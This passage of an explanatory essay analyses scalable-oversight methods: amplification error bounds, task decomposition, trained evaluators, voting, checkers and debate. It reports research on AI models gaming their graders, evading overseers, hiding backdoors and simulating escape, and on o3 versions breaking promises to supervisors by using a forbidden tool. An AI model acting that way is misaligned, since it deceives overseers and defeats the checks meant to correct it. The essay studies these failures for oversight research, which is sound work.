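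The bound also requires δ to be low at every level, not just on average. Suppose training questions are spread evenly over the bottom level and the ten above it, ρ is 1.5, and X departs from its labels on 0.1% of the questions. If all the mistakes are at the bottom level, the error rate there is 1.1%. Mistakes there are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the bound on the top error is 63%, compared with 17% if the error rate were the same at every level. Sampling each level in proportion to the factor that multiplies its mistakes fixes this. About 34% of the training questions then come from the bottom level and only 0.6% from the top, and an average error rate of 0.1% over this mixture again gives a bound of 17%.

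### The first experiments

The experiments of 2018 tested whether this process learns anything at all when the labels depend on the learner's own answers. A hand-written algorithm, H, stood in for the person. To avoid calling H for every question, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict how H would split questions and combine answers. Four processes ran side by side:

- H answered some questions with X's help, and the system recorded each of its decisions.
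- The second model trained on these records.
- The second model and X together answered many more questions.
- X trained on those answers.

X started with small problems and moved to larger ones whenever it predicted at least 85% of its labels. The process was stable on all five tasks. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per task, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, but it used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. The experiments gave fairly good support to the practical claim that a model can learn how to split a problem from far fewer examples than it would need to learn the solution directly.

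They are much weaker evidence about how errors grow. In the permutation task, both halves of the calculation have to be right. A permutation never sends two items to the same place, so a wrong item at the halfway point gives a wrong result unless a second mistake cancels it. That makes ρ = 2. But the task has only five levels, and H doesn't need X's help at the lowest because it gets the result of a single shuffle from a lookup that is always correct. The recursion then gives 31δ at the top, or 3.1% for δ = 0.001. A scheme with ρ = 2 can therefore appear to work well at this depth and have no useful bound at ten levels.

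The shortest-path task doesn't fit the recursion at all. To find the first step on the shortest route between two points, H asks X the same question, so a tree of these questions would never end. H gets a second candidate by asking X again or picking a random neighbour, checks both candidates against the graph, and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. This works because each round can improve slightly on X's previous guess, and the checks filter out some of X's bad guesses.

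Christiano and colleagues thought slight improvements would be enough for real tasks too. They sketched how to compare two designs for a city's public transport by splitting the question into usefulness, cost and risks, each with further subquestions. They thought the split doesn't have to be efficient, because if ten copies of X do even 10% better than one, the result is still a useful training signal. They may be right that this is enough for X to keep improving, but the error bound requires more than steady improvement, because answers can improve every round and still be far from correct.

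### A chain of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat errors along a chain differently. They study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. A step fails when the stronger model defeats its overseer, and the whole chain succeeds only if every step does.

To estimate how often that happens, they had language models play four games. In each, an overseer called the Guard tries to stop an opponent called Houdini:

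- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify a hidden killer before it eliminates too many of them.
- In Debate, the Guard is a judge who decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for hidden malicious behaviour that Houdini inserted.
- In Wargames, the Guard monitors a simulated AI that is trying to escape from the company that built it, and another model narrates the story and decides whether it got out.

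Engels and colleagues turned the win rates into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A Guard rated *E*_G beats a Houdini rated *E*_H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)). They then fitted lines relating a model's rating in each game to its general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating.

To oversee a model far above the first Guard, the gap in general ability can be divided into *n* equal steps. The probability of overall success is the product of the *n* win probabilities. Adding steps makes each contest easier for the Guard but increases the number of contests that must be won. Suppose a Guard beats an equally able Houdini 91% of the time, and ratings in both roles rise point for point with general ability. For a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three. If Houdini had the advantage at equal ability, a single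 step would be best.

With the fitted lines and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates at a gap of 400 points were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they fall further at larger gaps. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the Debate figure is less good than it looks. All four rates are extrapolations from single contests in which models were prompted to play the Houdinis. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date as estimates for current systems.

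In the recursion, such a chain has ρ = 1, because each level has only one overseer whose failure matters. Its failure rate is therefore at most the sum of its steps' failure rates. The results are bad because the individual steps fail so often. In the two-step example, each step fails 24% of the time, so the chain fails at most 48% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. The product formula, which assumes independence, gives 42%. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors either compound or shrink.

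The two models also differ in the effect of a failure. In the regret argument, a wrong answer adds to the average loss and training continues. A Houdini that wins becomes the next overseer and may let later failures through. Christiano raised this case in the same comment thread. He wrote that retraining deals with ordinary mistakes on new questions, but that the harder problem is a model whose mistake is to disable the mechanism meant to correct it.

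## Recursive task decomposition and trained evaluators

The error bounds for amplification assume that every split is valid, meaning that correct subanswers give a correct answer. One-against-all guarantees this by construction, but it is a hypothesis for open-ended tasks such as planning a research project. This hypothesis, usually called factored cognition, is that people or models can do difficult intellectual work by splitting it into small tasks for workers who each see little of the rest.

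Recursive reward modelling trains an evaluator and then trains another model to score well with it. This requires the further assumption that the evaluator's measured error stays accurate for outputs that training has selected for high scores.

### The case for splitting and the objections

The useful version of the decomposition hypothesis is that hard tasks split into parts that still make sense to whoever judges them. Any computation can be split into steps that take no skill, because people could act as the switches of a computer and run any program by hand. But people who ran an AI program this way would not understand what it was doing, so their good judgment would give no assurance about the result. Production lines and competitive markets show that some work does split well.

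John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that most intellectual work does not split well into subtasks. His main evidence is that ordinary companies have strong incentives to divide work well and often fail. When a business needs a contract, the owner knows what the contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects an owner with legal training to write a much better contract than the two of them together, whereas the pair would do equally well if the work split well. Engineers on one project often need overlapping knowledge for a similar reason. The best fix for a faulty laser may be to change an algorithm, which nobody would find by answering a question about the laser alone.

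He adds that a scheme that keeps splitting tasks needs every part to split well, because one that doesn't can ruin the result. This is true when the results are combined with AND, but an aggregator with some redundancy could tolerate a few such parts.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that companies are a poor model for AI systems, because copies of one model don't compete for promotion and a good procedure for dividing work has to be designed only once for all of them. Amplification also involves far more workers than a company does, since 100 rounds with two subquestions per call approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but he had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who shared the same goals, and he thinks organisations get worse as they grow. He also expects an urgent, persuasive and wrong message to travel up the tree more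 easily than a dull correct one, even if every worker is honest. He described his criticism as deliberately one-sided.

Even when splitting a task works, the resulting system might pursue something none of its workers would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, makes this point with John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese text. The room may converse in Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the food they like. Similarly, good people who operate the parts of a computer have no say in whether its program does good or harm if they don't understand the program.

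Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that has no obvious everyday metaphor. Suppose each worker starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stops at the end of that day. He doesn't see how such workers could invent the method, except by running a program that none of them understands.

In replies alongside the text, Christiano agrees that aligned workers can carry out unaligned optimisation, and says he never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. His plan is to build weak agents without harmful optimisation inside them, combine them in ways that add capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he proposed settling it with experiments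 on simple tasks where the two of them expect different results.

A bound on leaf errors can't settle this dispute, because every leaf answer can be right while the system does something that no question in the tree covers. The split is then invalid, like the one in the drug report.

### Experiments with people and models

The research organisation Ought ran an early test in which people took turns working on a programming puzzle. Each participant worked for a few minutes, left notes in a shared document and handed over to the next. Wentworth relays one participant's account that people spent most of their time catching up and repeating earlier work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. This is weak evidence about decomposition trees, because the turns were very short and nobody in a relay plans the split or combines the answers. One researcher who is more hopeful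 about decomposition had predicted the poor result, and later said that 30-minute turns would have looked much more promising.

OpenAI built its book summaries from summaries of smaller sections, and splitting the books this way may be partly why the summaries left out important details. Someone who has read only chapter 2 can't know that a passing remark there explains a murder in chapter 30, so good summaries of every chapter can still combine into a poor summary of the book.

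*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates this loss from the others. It divides the score on a split task by the ideal score and writes the result as a product of three ratios. The first is the best score achievable from perfect partial answers, as a share of the ideal score. The other two measure the losses from an imperfect combiner and from errors in the partial answers. If the ratios are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, the system gets 81% of the ideal score, and perfect partial answers would raise that only to 86%.

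One of Xu and colleagues' tasks, finding the second-smallest number in a long list, shows how splitting a task can fail even when every worker answers correctly. Suppose one worker gets 3, 8 and 9 and another gets 4, 6 and 7. If each returns the second-smallest number in its part, the combiner receives 8 and 6 and cannot recover the right answer, 4. In their system, a planning model avoids this by instructing each worker to return its two smallest numbers. In their experiments with 2024 models, a weaker model working on very long inputs in parts could beat GPT-4o reading everything at once, except where the parts depended heavily on each other.

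*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests most directly whether correct parts give a correct whole. Models had to multiply two strings of symbols position by position, a task from quantum mechanics. Some products also contribute a factor, and these factors multiply into one overall phase. Models that did this in one go were reliable up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, which is a good reason to split the task. The researchers had models cut the strings into two or three chunks, multiply each chunk separately and merge the results. They counted how often the merged answer was right when every chunk was right.

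| Model | Chunks | Split carried out faithfully | Merged answer right, given correct chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 99% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 99% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 98% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 76% | 76% |

When Hou and colleagues ignored the phase, both models merged correct chunks perfectly, so Flash's mistakes came from the phase, the one quantity that depends on all the chunks together. Splitting in two raised the length at which Pro got half its answers wrong from about 80 symbols to 136.

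These rates matter more in a deep tree. Merging mistakes enter the bound just as invalid splits do, and here ρ = 2 because both halves must be right. If every merge failed at Pro's rate of 0.2%, five levels of halving would add at most 31 × 0.2%, or 6.2%, to the bound on the top error. At Flash's rate of 18%, the bound would exceed 100% at the third level. The task is also unusually easy to decompose, since people know exactly how to split it and merge the results.

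In newer systems, the model decides how to split the task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long text as a variable in a programming environment and let GPT-5 write code to search it, cut it up and call a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, on the pieces. They varied how many levels of calls the system could make. They tested it on questions about a code repository (CodeQA), research questions over 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), counting questions that depend on nearly every entry in a long list (OOLONG), and questions that depend on nearly every pair of entries (OOLONG-Pairs).

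| Set-up | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code but no calls to a model | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, whose inputs are too long for GPT-5 to read directly, nearly all of the gain came from the programming environment, and decomposition added little. On OOLONG, code alone did worse than GPT-5 by itself, and the gain came from the first level of calls. Performance kept improving substantially with depth only on OOLONG-Pairs, which has just 20 questions.

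*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a small reproduction, found that extra recursion depth hurt performance. One level of calls raised DeepSeek v3.2 from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG, but with two levels the models made endless further calls and produced badly formatted or invented answers. On a simple search task, recursion cut DeepSeek's accuracy from 100% to 70%. The exact percentages are unreliable because the reproduction used one run of 20 samples per condition.

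Models can learn to split tasks better. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to delegate subtasks to copies of itself in two text-based games. One of their rewards went to delegations that covered a large share of the work in a successful tree of subtasks. In a game where subtasks depend on each other, adding this reward raised the success rate on the hardest level from 5.4% to 22.9%. In a crafting game, the average success rate was about the same with the reward (74.3%) as without it (74.8%).

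Recursive decomposition therefore works on many tasks, and it works best when the steps are known in advance. For example, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into single steps and corrects errors at each step. A theoretical analysis, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), has to assume that every step has some chance of succeeding from every correct starting point, and this assumption depends on finding a suitable split.

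Most of these tasks also have answers that a program can check. Oversight is for tasks without such answers, where the small questions may still be hard. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming. They think splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research. They also warn that correct findings that share a hidden assumption can combine into a wrong conclusion.

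### When training selects the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose a model proposes solutions to a hard problem and 1% of them are correct. A trained evaluator accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts all 100 correct ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Its error rate over all proposals is 0.99%, but 49.7% of the solutions it accepts (99 of 199) are wrong.

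The harder the problem, the worse this gets, although the evaluator's average error hardly changes:

| Correct proposals | Evaluator's error on all proposals | Wrong solutions among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.90% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 49.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.00% | 90.9% |

The evaluator is the same in every row, but its two error rates are measured on different induced distributions. It errs on 0.99% of all the solutions the model proposes and on 49.7% of those it accepts. The second rate applies to anyone who samples until the evaluator accepts a solution.

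A simple inequality covers the general case. If optimisation makes no output more than *M* times as likely as before, it makes no mistake more than *M* times as likely either, so

error after optimisation ≤ *M* × error before.

Sampling until acceptance multiplies the probability of each accepted solution by 10,000/199, or about 50, which raises 0.99% to about 49.7%. The bound is exact here because the evaluator errs only by accepting incorrect solutions.

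Reinforcement learning can do worse than this. The 99 wrong solutions earn the same reward as the 100 correct ones, so a model that produces only these wrong solutions gets a perfect score. This takes an *M* of only 101. If the wrong solutions are easier to produce, the model will probably learn to produce them first.

RLHF often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but in this example the penalty barely distinguishes the two outcomes. The divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9, if the model moves to the whole set of accepted solutions, and ln 101, or about 4.6, if it moves to only the wrong ones.

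In recursive reward modelling, these mistakes also affect the next level. If an agent checks experiments and half of its accepted reports are wrong, an evaluator that relies on those reports has a base error of about 50%, not the 0.99% from the original test.

Some mistakes may be so rare in ordinary outputs that an evaluator never sees them in testing. In Yudkowsky's example, an evaluator can easily run a program and check that it solves a Rubik's Cube, but would find it much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. Christiano proposes an overseer that is smarter than the agent and can examine its reasoning, together with methods for finding the situations in which the agent would behave worst. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed".

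### What retraining can restore

The natural remedy is to label the optimised outputs and retrain the evaluator on them, as DAgger does with the states a learner reaches. Suppose the retrained evaluator accepts all 100 correct solutions in the example and 1% of the 99 wrong ones. About one of the 101 accepted solutions is then wrong, so the error rate among them is back to about 1%.

That figure holds until the model trains against the new evaluator, because the training changes the distribution again. A no-regret bound covers only the average over past rounds. An overseer who wants a figure for the final model therefore has to stop training it and label a fresh sample of its outputs.

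Retraining also can't correct mistakes that the people who supply the labels share. If they spot only 50 of the 99 wrong solutions, the retrained evaluator learns to accept the other 49, and a third of the accepted solutions are still wrong. More rounds with the same people won't remove these mistakes, and training the model further can make them more common.

The experiments by Lyu and colleagues show how much depends on the labels. Before delegating a subtask, their model writes a list of weighted criteria for success. Afterward, it scores the result against the list, and that score is the reward. A model that both writes and applies its own criteria could learn to give itself high scores. To prevent this, the researchers periodically collected several attempts at the same subtask and had a program or an outside language model mark each as a success or a failure. They then trained the model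 to write criteria that rank the successes above the failures.

In the game with interdependent subtasks, this training raised the model's success rate from 51.1% to 60.3%. An earlier method that used the outside judge directly scored slightly above 51.1%. In the crafting game, the training raised the rate from 72.3% to 74.8%, but the rate fell to 65.8% when the researchers added a label-free reward for criteria that spread the scores apart. Programs measured success on the full tasks, so the model overrating its own work can't explain the gains. The study tested one small model on two artificial games and relied on outside labels, which are much harder to get for open-ended work.

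### Models that aim at the grader

Better labels change which behaviour earns reward, but a model may respond by learning what the grader rewards without adopting the intended goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking and measure it by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They fine-tune one copy of a model on invented articles and memos which state that the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy does what its documents say the grader rewards, the model prioritises the grader's preference over the leadership's. The documents give the two parties opposite preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that its developers shared it.

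The researchers applied this to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. They began with neutral choices of coding style, such as two ways of building a list. Later versions tended to favor the grader more over users or developers, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't complete the task without that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises, each from about 300 attempts:

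| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the table's 87% rate even before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Its dishonesty largely disappeared once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

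In a reasonable check of the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and the method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The results apply to the coding tasks in the study and to a run without safety training, so they don't give a rate for released models.

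A model of this kind is a problem for recursive reward modelling even if the evaluator is accurate. Penalising broken promises may teach the model only that this grader checks promises. While it expects a check, it behaves just like a model that cares about honesty, so there is no error for retraining to correct. Its outputs on graded tasks are a biased sample of its behaviour, because it may act differently when it believes nobody will grade the result.

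## Repetition, checking and errors that occur together

The stability bounds allow for mistakes in the worst possible pattern, and they become useless after a few levels when every node computes an AND. Independent mistakes do far less damage, because a second attempt at the same question usually reveals them. If an overseer can rely on mistakes being independent, repetition or checking can make each node reliable enough for a deep tree.

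### Asking the same question several times

Three judges answer a question, each is wrong with probability ε, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) and all three with probability ε³, so the majority is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. For ε = 1%, that is about 0.03%. If the judges always err on the same questions, the error stays at 1%. In the worst case, exactly two judges are wrong on 1.5% of the questions, with each of the three possible pairs wrong on 0.5%. This gives the stability bound of 1.5ε, about fifty times the error for independent mistakes.

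For the AND tree of width 3 and depth 10, a leaf error of 0.1% gave a meaningless bound of 59 on the top error. Three independent judgments per leaf reduce the leaf error to about 3 in a million and the bound to 18%. Five reduce the leaf error to 1 in 100 million and the bound to 0.06%.

These figures assume that nobody makes a mistake when combining the answers. John von Neumann studied the general problem in 1956, asking how to build a reliable machine when every component can fail. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, describes the answer that he and later theorists reached: redundancy and error correction keep a long computation reliable as long as the components are better than some threshold. A tree of three-way votes has such a threshold. If whoever counts a vote reports the opposite result with probability δ, and all mistakes are independent, an error of *e* at one level becomes

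δ + (1 − 2δ)(3*e*² − 2*e*³)

at the next. With δ = 0.1%, the error settles at just over 0.1% and stays there at any depth. If δ is above 1/6, it drifts towards 50%.

Christiano raised the same problem for AI agents in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. Combining ten agents into a more capable one can multiply their failure rate by ten, so each round of amplification needs a second step that brings the rate back down. He proposed drawing three agents at random, letting them talk, having each propose an action, and then having all three vote on which proposals to approve. If 1% of agents are malicious, at least two of the three are malicious only about 3 times in 10,000. If only one is malicious, the other two have to recognise a good proposal. If they always do, a round that multiplies failures by ten and then takes a vote turns a failure rate of ε into about 300ε². The rate therefore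 shrinks from round to round if it starts below 1 in 300, and grows if it starts higher.

Open-ended tasks make this harder than an ordinary majority vote, because they have many good answers. An agent that picks at random from 99 good plans and one bad plan will rarely produce the same good plan twice. If the agents can't tell which plans are good, no vote will get the failure rate below 1%. A malicious agent that is much cleverer than the other two could also mislead them. The method only deals with random failures, because a question that misleads an agent every time will also mislead ten copies of it. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, security amplification, and hoped to solve it by splitting questions into pieces too simple to mislead anyone.

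### Checking every node

A good checker can achieve the same reliability with far fewer attempts. Let it accept correct answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α. By Bayes' rule, an answer that passes the check has

odds of being correct = odds before the check × β/α.

Aksu calls this the verification odds law. In his example, a solver is right 55% of the time and the checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so each check an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is correct by 4. Answers that pass one check are right 83% of the time, and those that pass five are right 99.9% of the time. The standard bound requires about 1,400 answers from the same solver to guarantee 99.9% by majority vote alone.

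Without any checks, recursion fails quickly. If a node is right only when its *b* subanswers are right and the combining step works, which happens with probability *c*, then

reliability at depth *d* = *c* × (reliability at depth *d* − 1)^*b*.

With *b* = 3, *c* = 0.9 and leaves that are right 55% of the time, reliability is 15% after one level, 0.3% after two and about 1 in 40 million after three.

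By the union bound, a tree with *N* nodes has a total error of at most δ if each node is checked until its own error is at most δ/*N*. The number of checks per node grows only with the logarithm of *N*. A tree of width 3 and depth 4 has 121 nodes and needs seven checks per node to keep the total error at or below 1%. At depth 10, the tree has 88,573 nodes, and twelve checks per node are enough.

The count of checks leaves out discarded work. A correct answer passes twelve of these checks in a row only 7% of the time, so the solver needs about 26 attempts per node. This extra work disappears if the checker never rejects a correct answer, as with a program that checks formal proofs.

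The theorem assumes that the checks are informative at every node, not just on average. It also assumes that their errors are independent of the solver's errors and of each other, conditional on whether the answer is correct. The table shows how the same solver and checker perform if 1% of wrong answers contain a flaw that every check misses.

| Checks passed | Error if checks are independent | Error if 1% of wrong answers pass every check |
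|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 17% | 18% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 0.32% | 2.3% |
| 7 | 0.005% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 0.000005% | 10.6% |

After four checks, further checking makes the remaining answers less reliable. Each new check still rejects a fifth of the correct answers but none of the answers with the hidden flaw, so the flawed answers make up a growing share of what is left.

Training a solver to get past the checker rewards it for exploiting these flaws. For this case, Aksu replaces α with the highest acceptance rate that any source of wrong answers can achieve. The theorem still holds if β is larger than this rate, but proving that β is larger requires a checker with a soundness guarantee. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about groups of weak reasoning models. They prove that repeated sampling raises the chance that some answer is correct,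 but can't by itself produce a critic that recognises the correct one. Reliable gains need an outside signal, such as the result of running the code or checking the proof, and most questions that need human oversight lack one.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* shows how far repetition can go under good conditions. The task is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure.

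The researchers' system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. The prompt contains the current position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and the model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER keeps sampling answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. It discards any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

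If a response is right with probability *p* and all the wrong responses agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The researchers found that roughly one short response in 1,000 was wrong. At that error rate, requiring a lead of two votes would leave a 65% chance of at least one mistake in the million moves, while requiring a lead of three would reduce it to 0.1%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. The researchers required a lead of three (*k* = 3), and MAKER solved the puzzle without a mistake. Most moves needed only three votes, though one needed 18 rounds.

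The puzzle is well suited to voting. Every position has one right move under the given strategy, so a program can compare answers by exact match. A short description of the disks contains everything the next call needs. Because the right answer to every step is known, the researchers could measure *p* on a random sample and choose *k* before the full run. They deliberately tested only whether models can carry out a plan, and they expect plans and ideas to be harder to vote on because good ones need not match word for word. The expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, since long sequences rarely agree exactly.

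Even here the mistakes were not quite independent. In two preliminary runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both. In the full run, independent errors would have made the first two votes both wrong on one or two steps at most. The actual count was much higher when long responses were kept and bad formatting was repaired, and discarding those responses brought it down. A few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason. If the model had been more likely than not to give the same wrong answer at even one of the million steps, extra votes would have made failure more certain. The paper suggests rewording the prompt or mixing different models where simple resampling isn't enough.

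### Mistakes that copies share

An average error rate is not enough to predict whether voting will work. A model might be wrong 1% of the time on 98% of questions and 90% of the time on the difficult 2%, for an average error of 2.8%. If its answers were wrong independently at that rate on every question, a majority of three would be wrong 0.23% of the time. The majority is actually wrong 2.0% of the time, and a thousand copies do no better, because adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the difficult questions.

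Aksu proves the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If the voters' mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters varies about as much as that of ten independent ones. In a decomposition tree, the mistakes that survive voting can still fall in the worst pattern, so the stability bound applies to them in full. To keep the top error below 5% in the AND tree with 59,049 leaves, fewer than one leaf question in a million can be one that a typical voter is more likely to get wrong than right.

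Bowkis and colleagues expect shared mistakes to be a particular problem if AI agents take over alignment research. Copies of a model have the same weights, and different models may have learned from the same data or inherited the biases of the same reward model. Human reviewers share biases, and separate studies often use the same methods. Some of these connections are easy to spot, but a group of results can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent.

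Their example is a set of ten research papers, each of which suggests that a new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). To illustrate how much a shared assumption matters, suppose that the prior probability of scheming is 50%, and that each paper has a 90% chance of being reassuring if the model isn't scheming and a 30% chance if it is. Ten independent reassuring papers then reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose that all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, that this theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten papers will be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of scheming is then 19%.

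No individual paper in this example needs to contain a mistake, so checking each one more carefully doesn't help. The same problem arises with any question whose subanswers are probabilities. If ten claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 35% if they are independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 90% if they aren't. The ten probabilities don't determine the answer, so the split is invalid until someone also asks how the claims are related. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to do this. They base their argument on how models are built and trained. They don't measure how strongly different models' mistakes are correlated, so the size of the effect is still unclear.

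### Judging safety proposals

Voting also needs judges who are right more often than not, and judges barely meet this condition on some questions that matter for AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that a model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers were confident about after discussion. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs with a clear gap between the scores. Other researchers would match the label on an estimated 77% of those pairs.

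The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

If we treat the labels as correct, the researchers' error rate is 23% and the best model's is 40%. If mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three would reduce these rates to 13% and 35%, and reaching 5% would take about 65 votes at the model's error rate. With a leaf error of 23%, the stability bound exceeds 100% after four levels, even for unanimous majorities of three. A sensible decomposition would replace such comparisons with easier questions, but they would have to be much easier.

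The models' mistakes are also partly systematic. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders reduces this bias, and the reported scores are already averaged this way. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. More votes wouldn't fix this, but removing the question from the prompt helped by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

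With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and the labels record researchers' opinions rather than how the research turned out. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time would probably catch some mistakes, since in 17% of the disagreements one of the researchers had misread the proposal. It would help less with the 23% that came from different expectations about what works, such as how well a technique will generalise.

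### Mistakes that an arguer can aim for

Human judges make systematic mistakes too, and a debater can steer towards them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can undermine oversight, and they reanalyse earlier work that had seemed to show benefits from a simple protocol. Asking more people would remove the mistakes if they were random, but when people reliably get a question wrong, the argument has to avoid depending on that question.

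Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate rule for handling such errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on any set of human judgments that small, so the judges' real mistakes can't have decided the result. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim holds despite errors on any ε-fraction of questions. Irving thinks something similar may hold for realistic debaters, but isn't confident.

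Bob's set is too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking it whether Bob would replace the answer to each question that comes up. The copy returns to its saved state after every question, so it can't adapt its choices to the debate. Sampling questions from μ shows whether it replaces too many answers. But the copy has to work out in advance which answers to replace, which could be very hard. Building the set step by step might help, but different branches of the argument can lead to overlapping questions, and Irving doesn't know how to share Bob's allowance among them.

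The choice of μ matters as much as ε. People may be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, while every question that skilled debaters reach falls in the other 1%. An overseer can instead take μ to be the induced distribution, by recording which questions trained debaters reach. But the overseer then needs separate evidence that people are usually right about those questions.

In the comments, Dai asked how to measure ε without correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger expert teams with more time could give better answers to some questions, which would provide a partial estimate. Otherwise, he suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it slightly. He called this "not amazing", since it sets ε based on competitiveness rather than safety.

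Dai also doubted that many true claims could survive the rule. If μ covers a million questions on all subjects and ε is 1%, Bob can replace 10,000 answers. The drug report depends on nine answers, so Bob can replace all of them and defeat the report even if it is sound.

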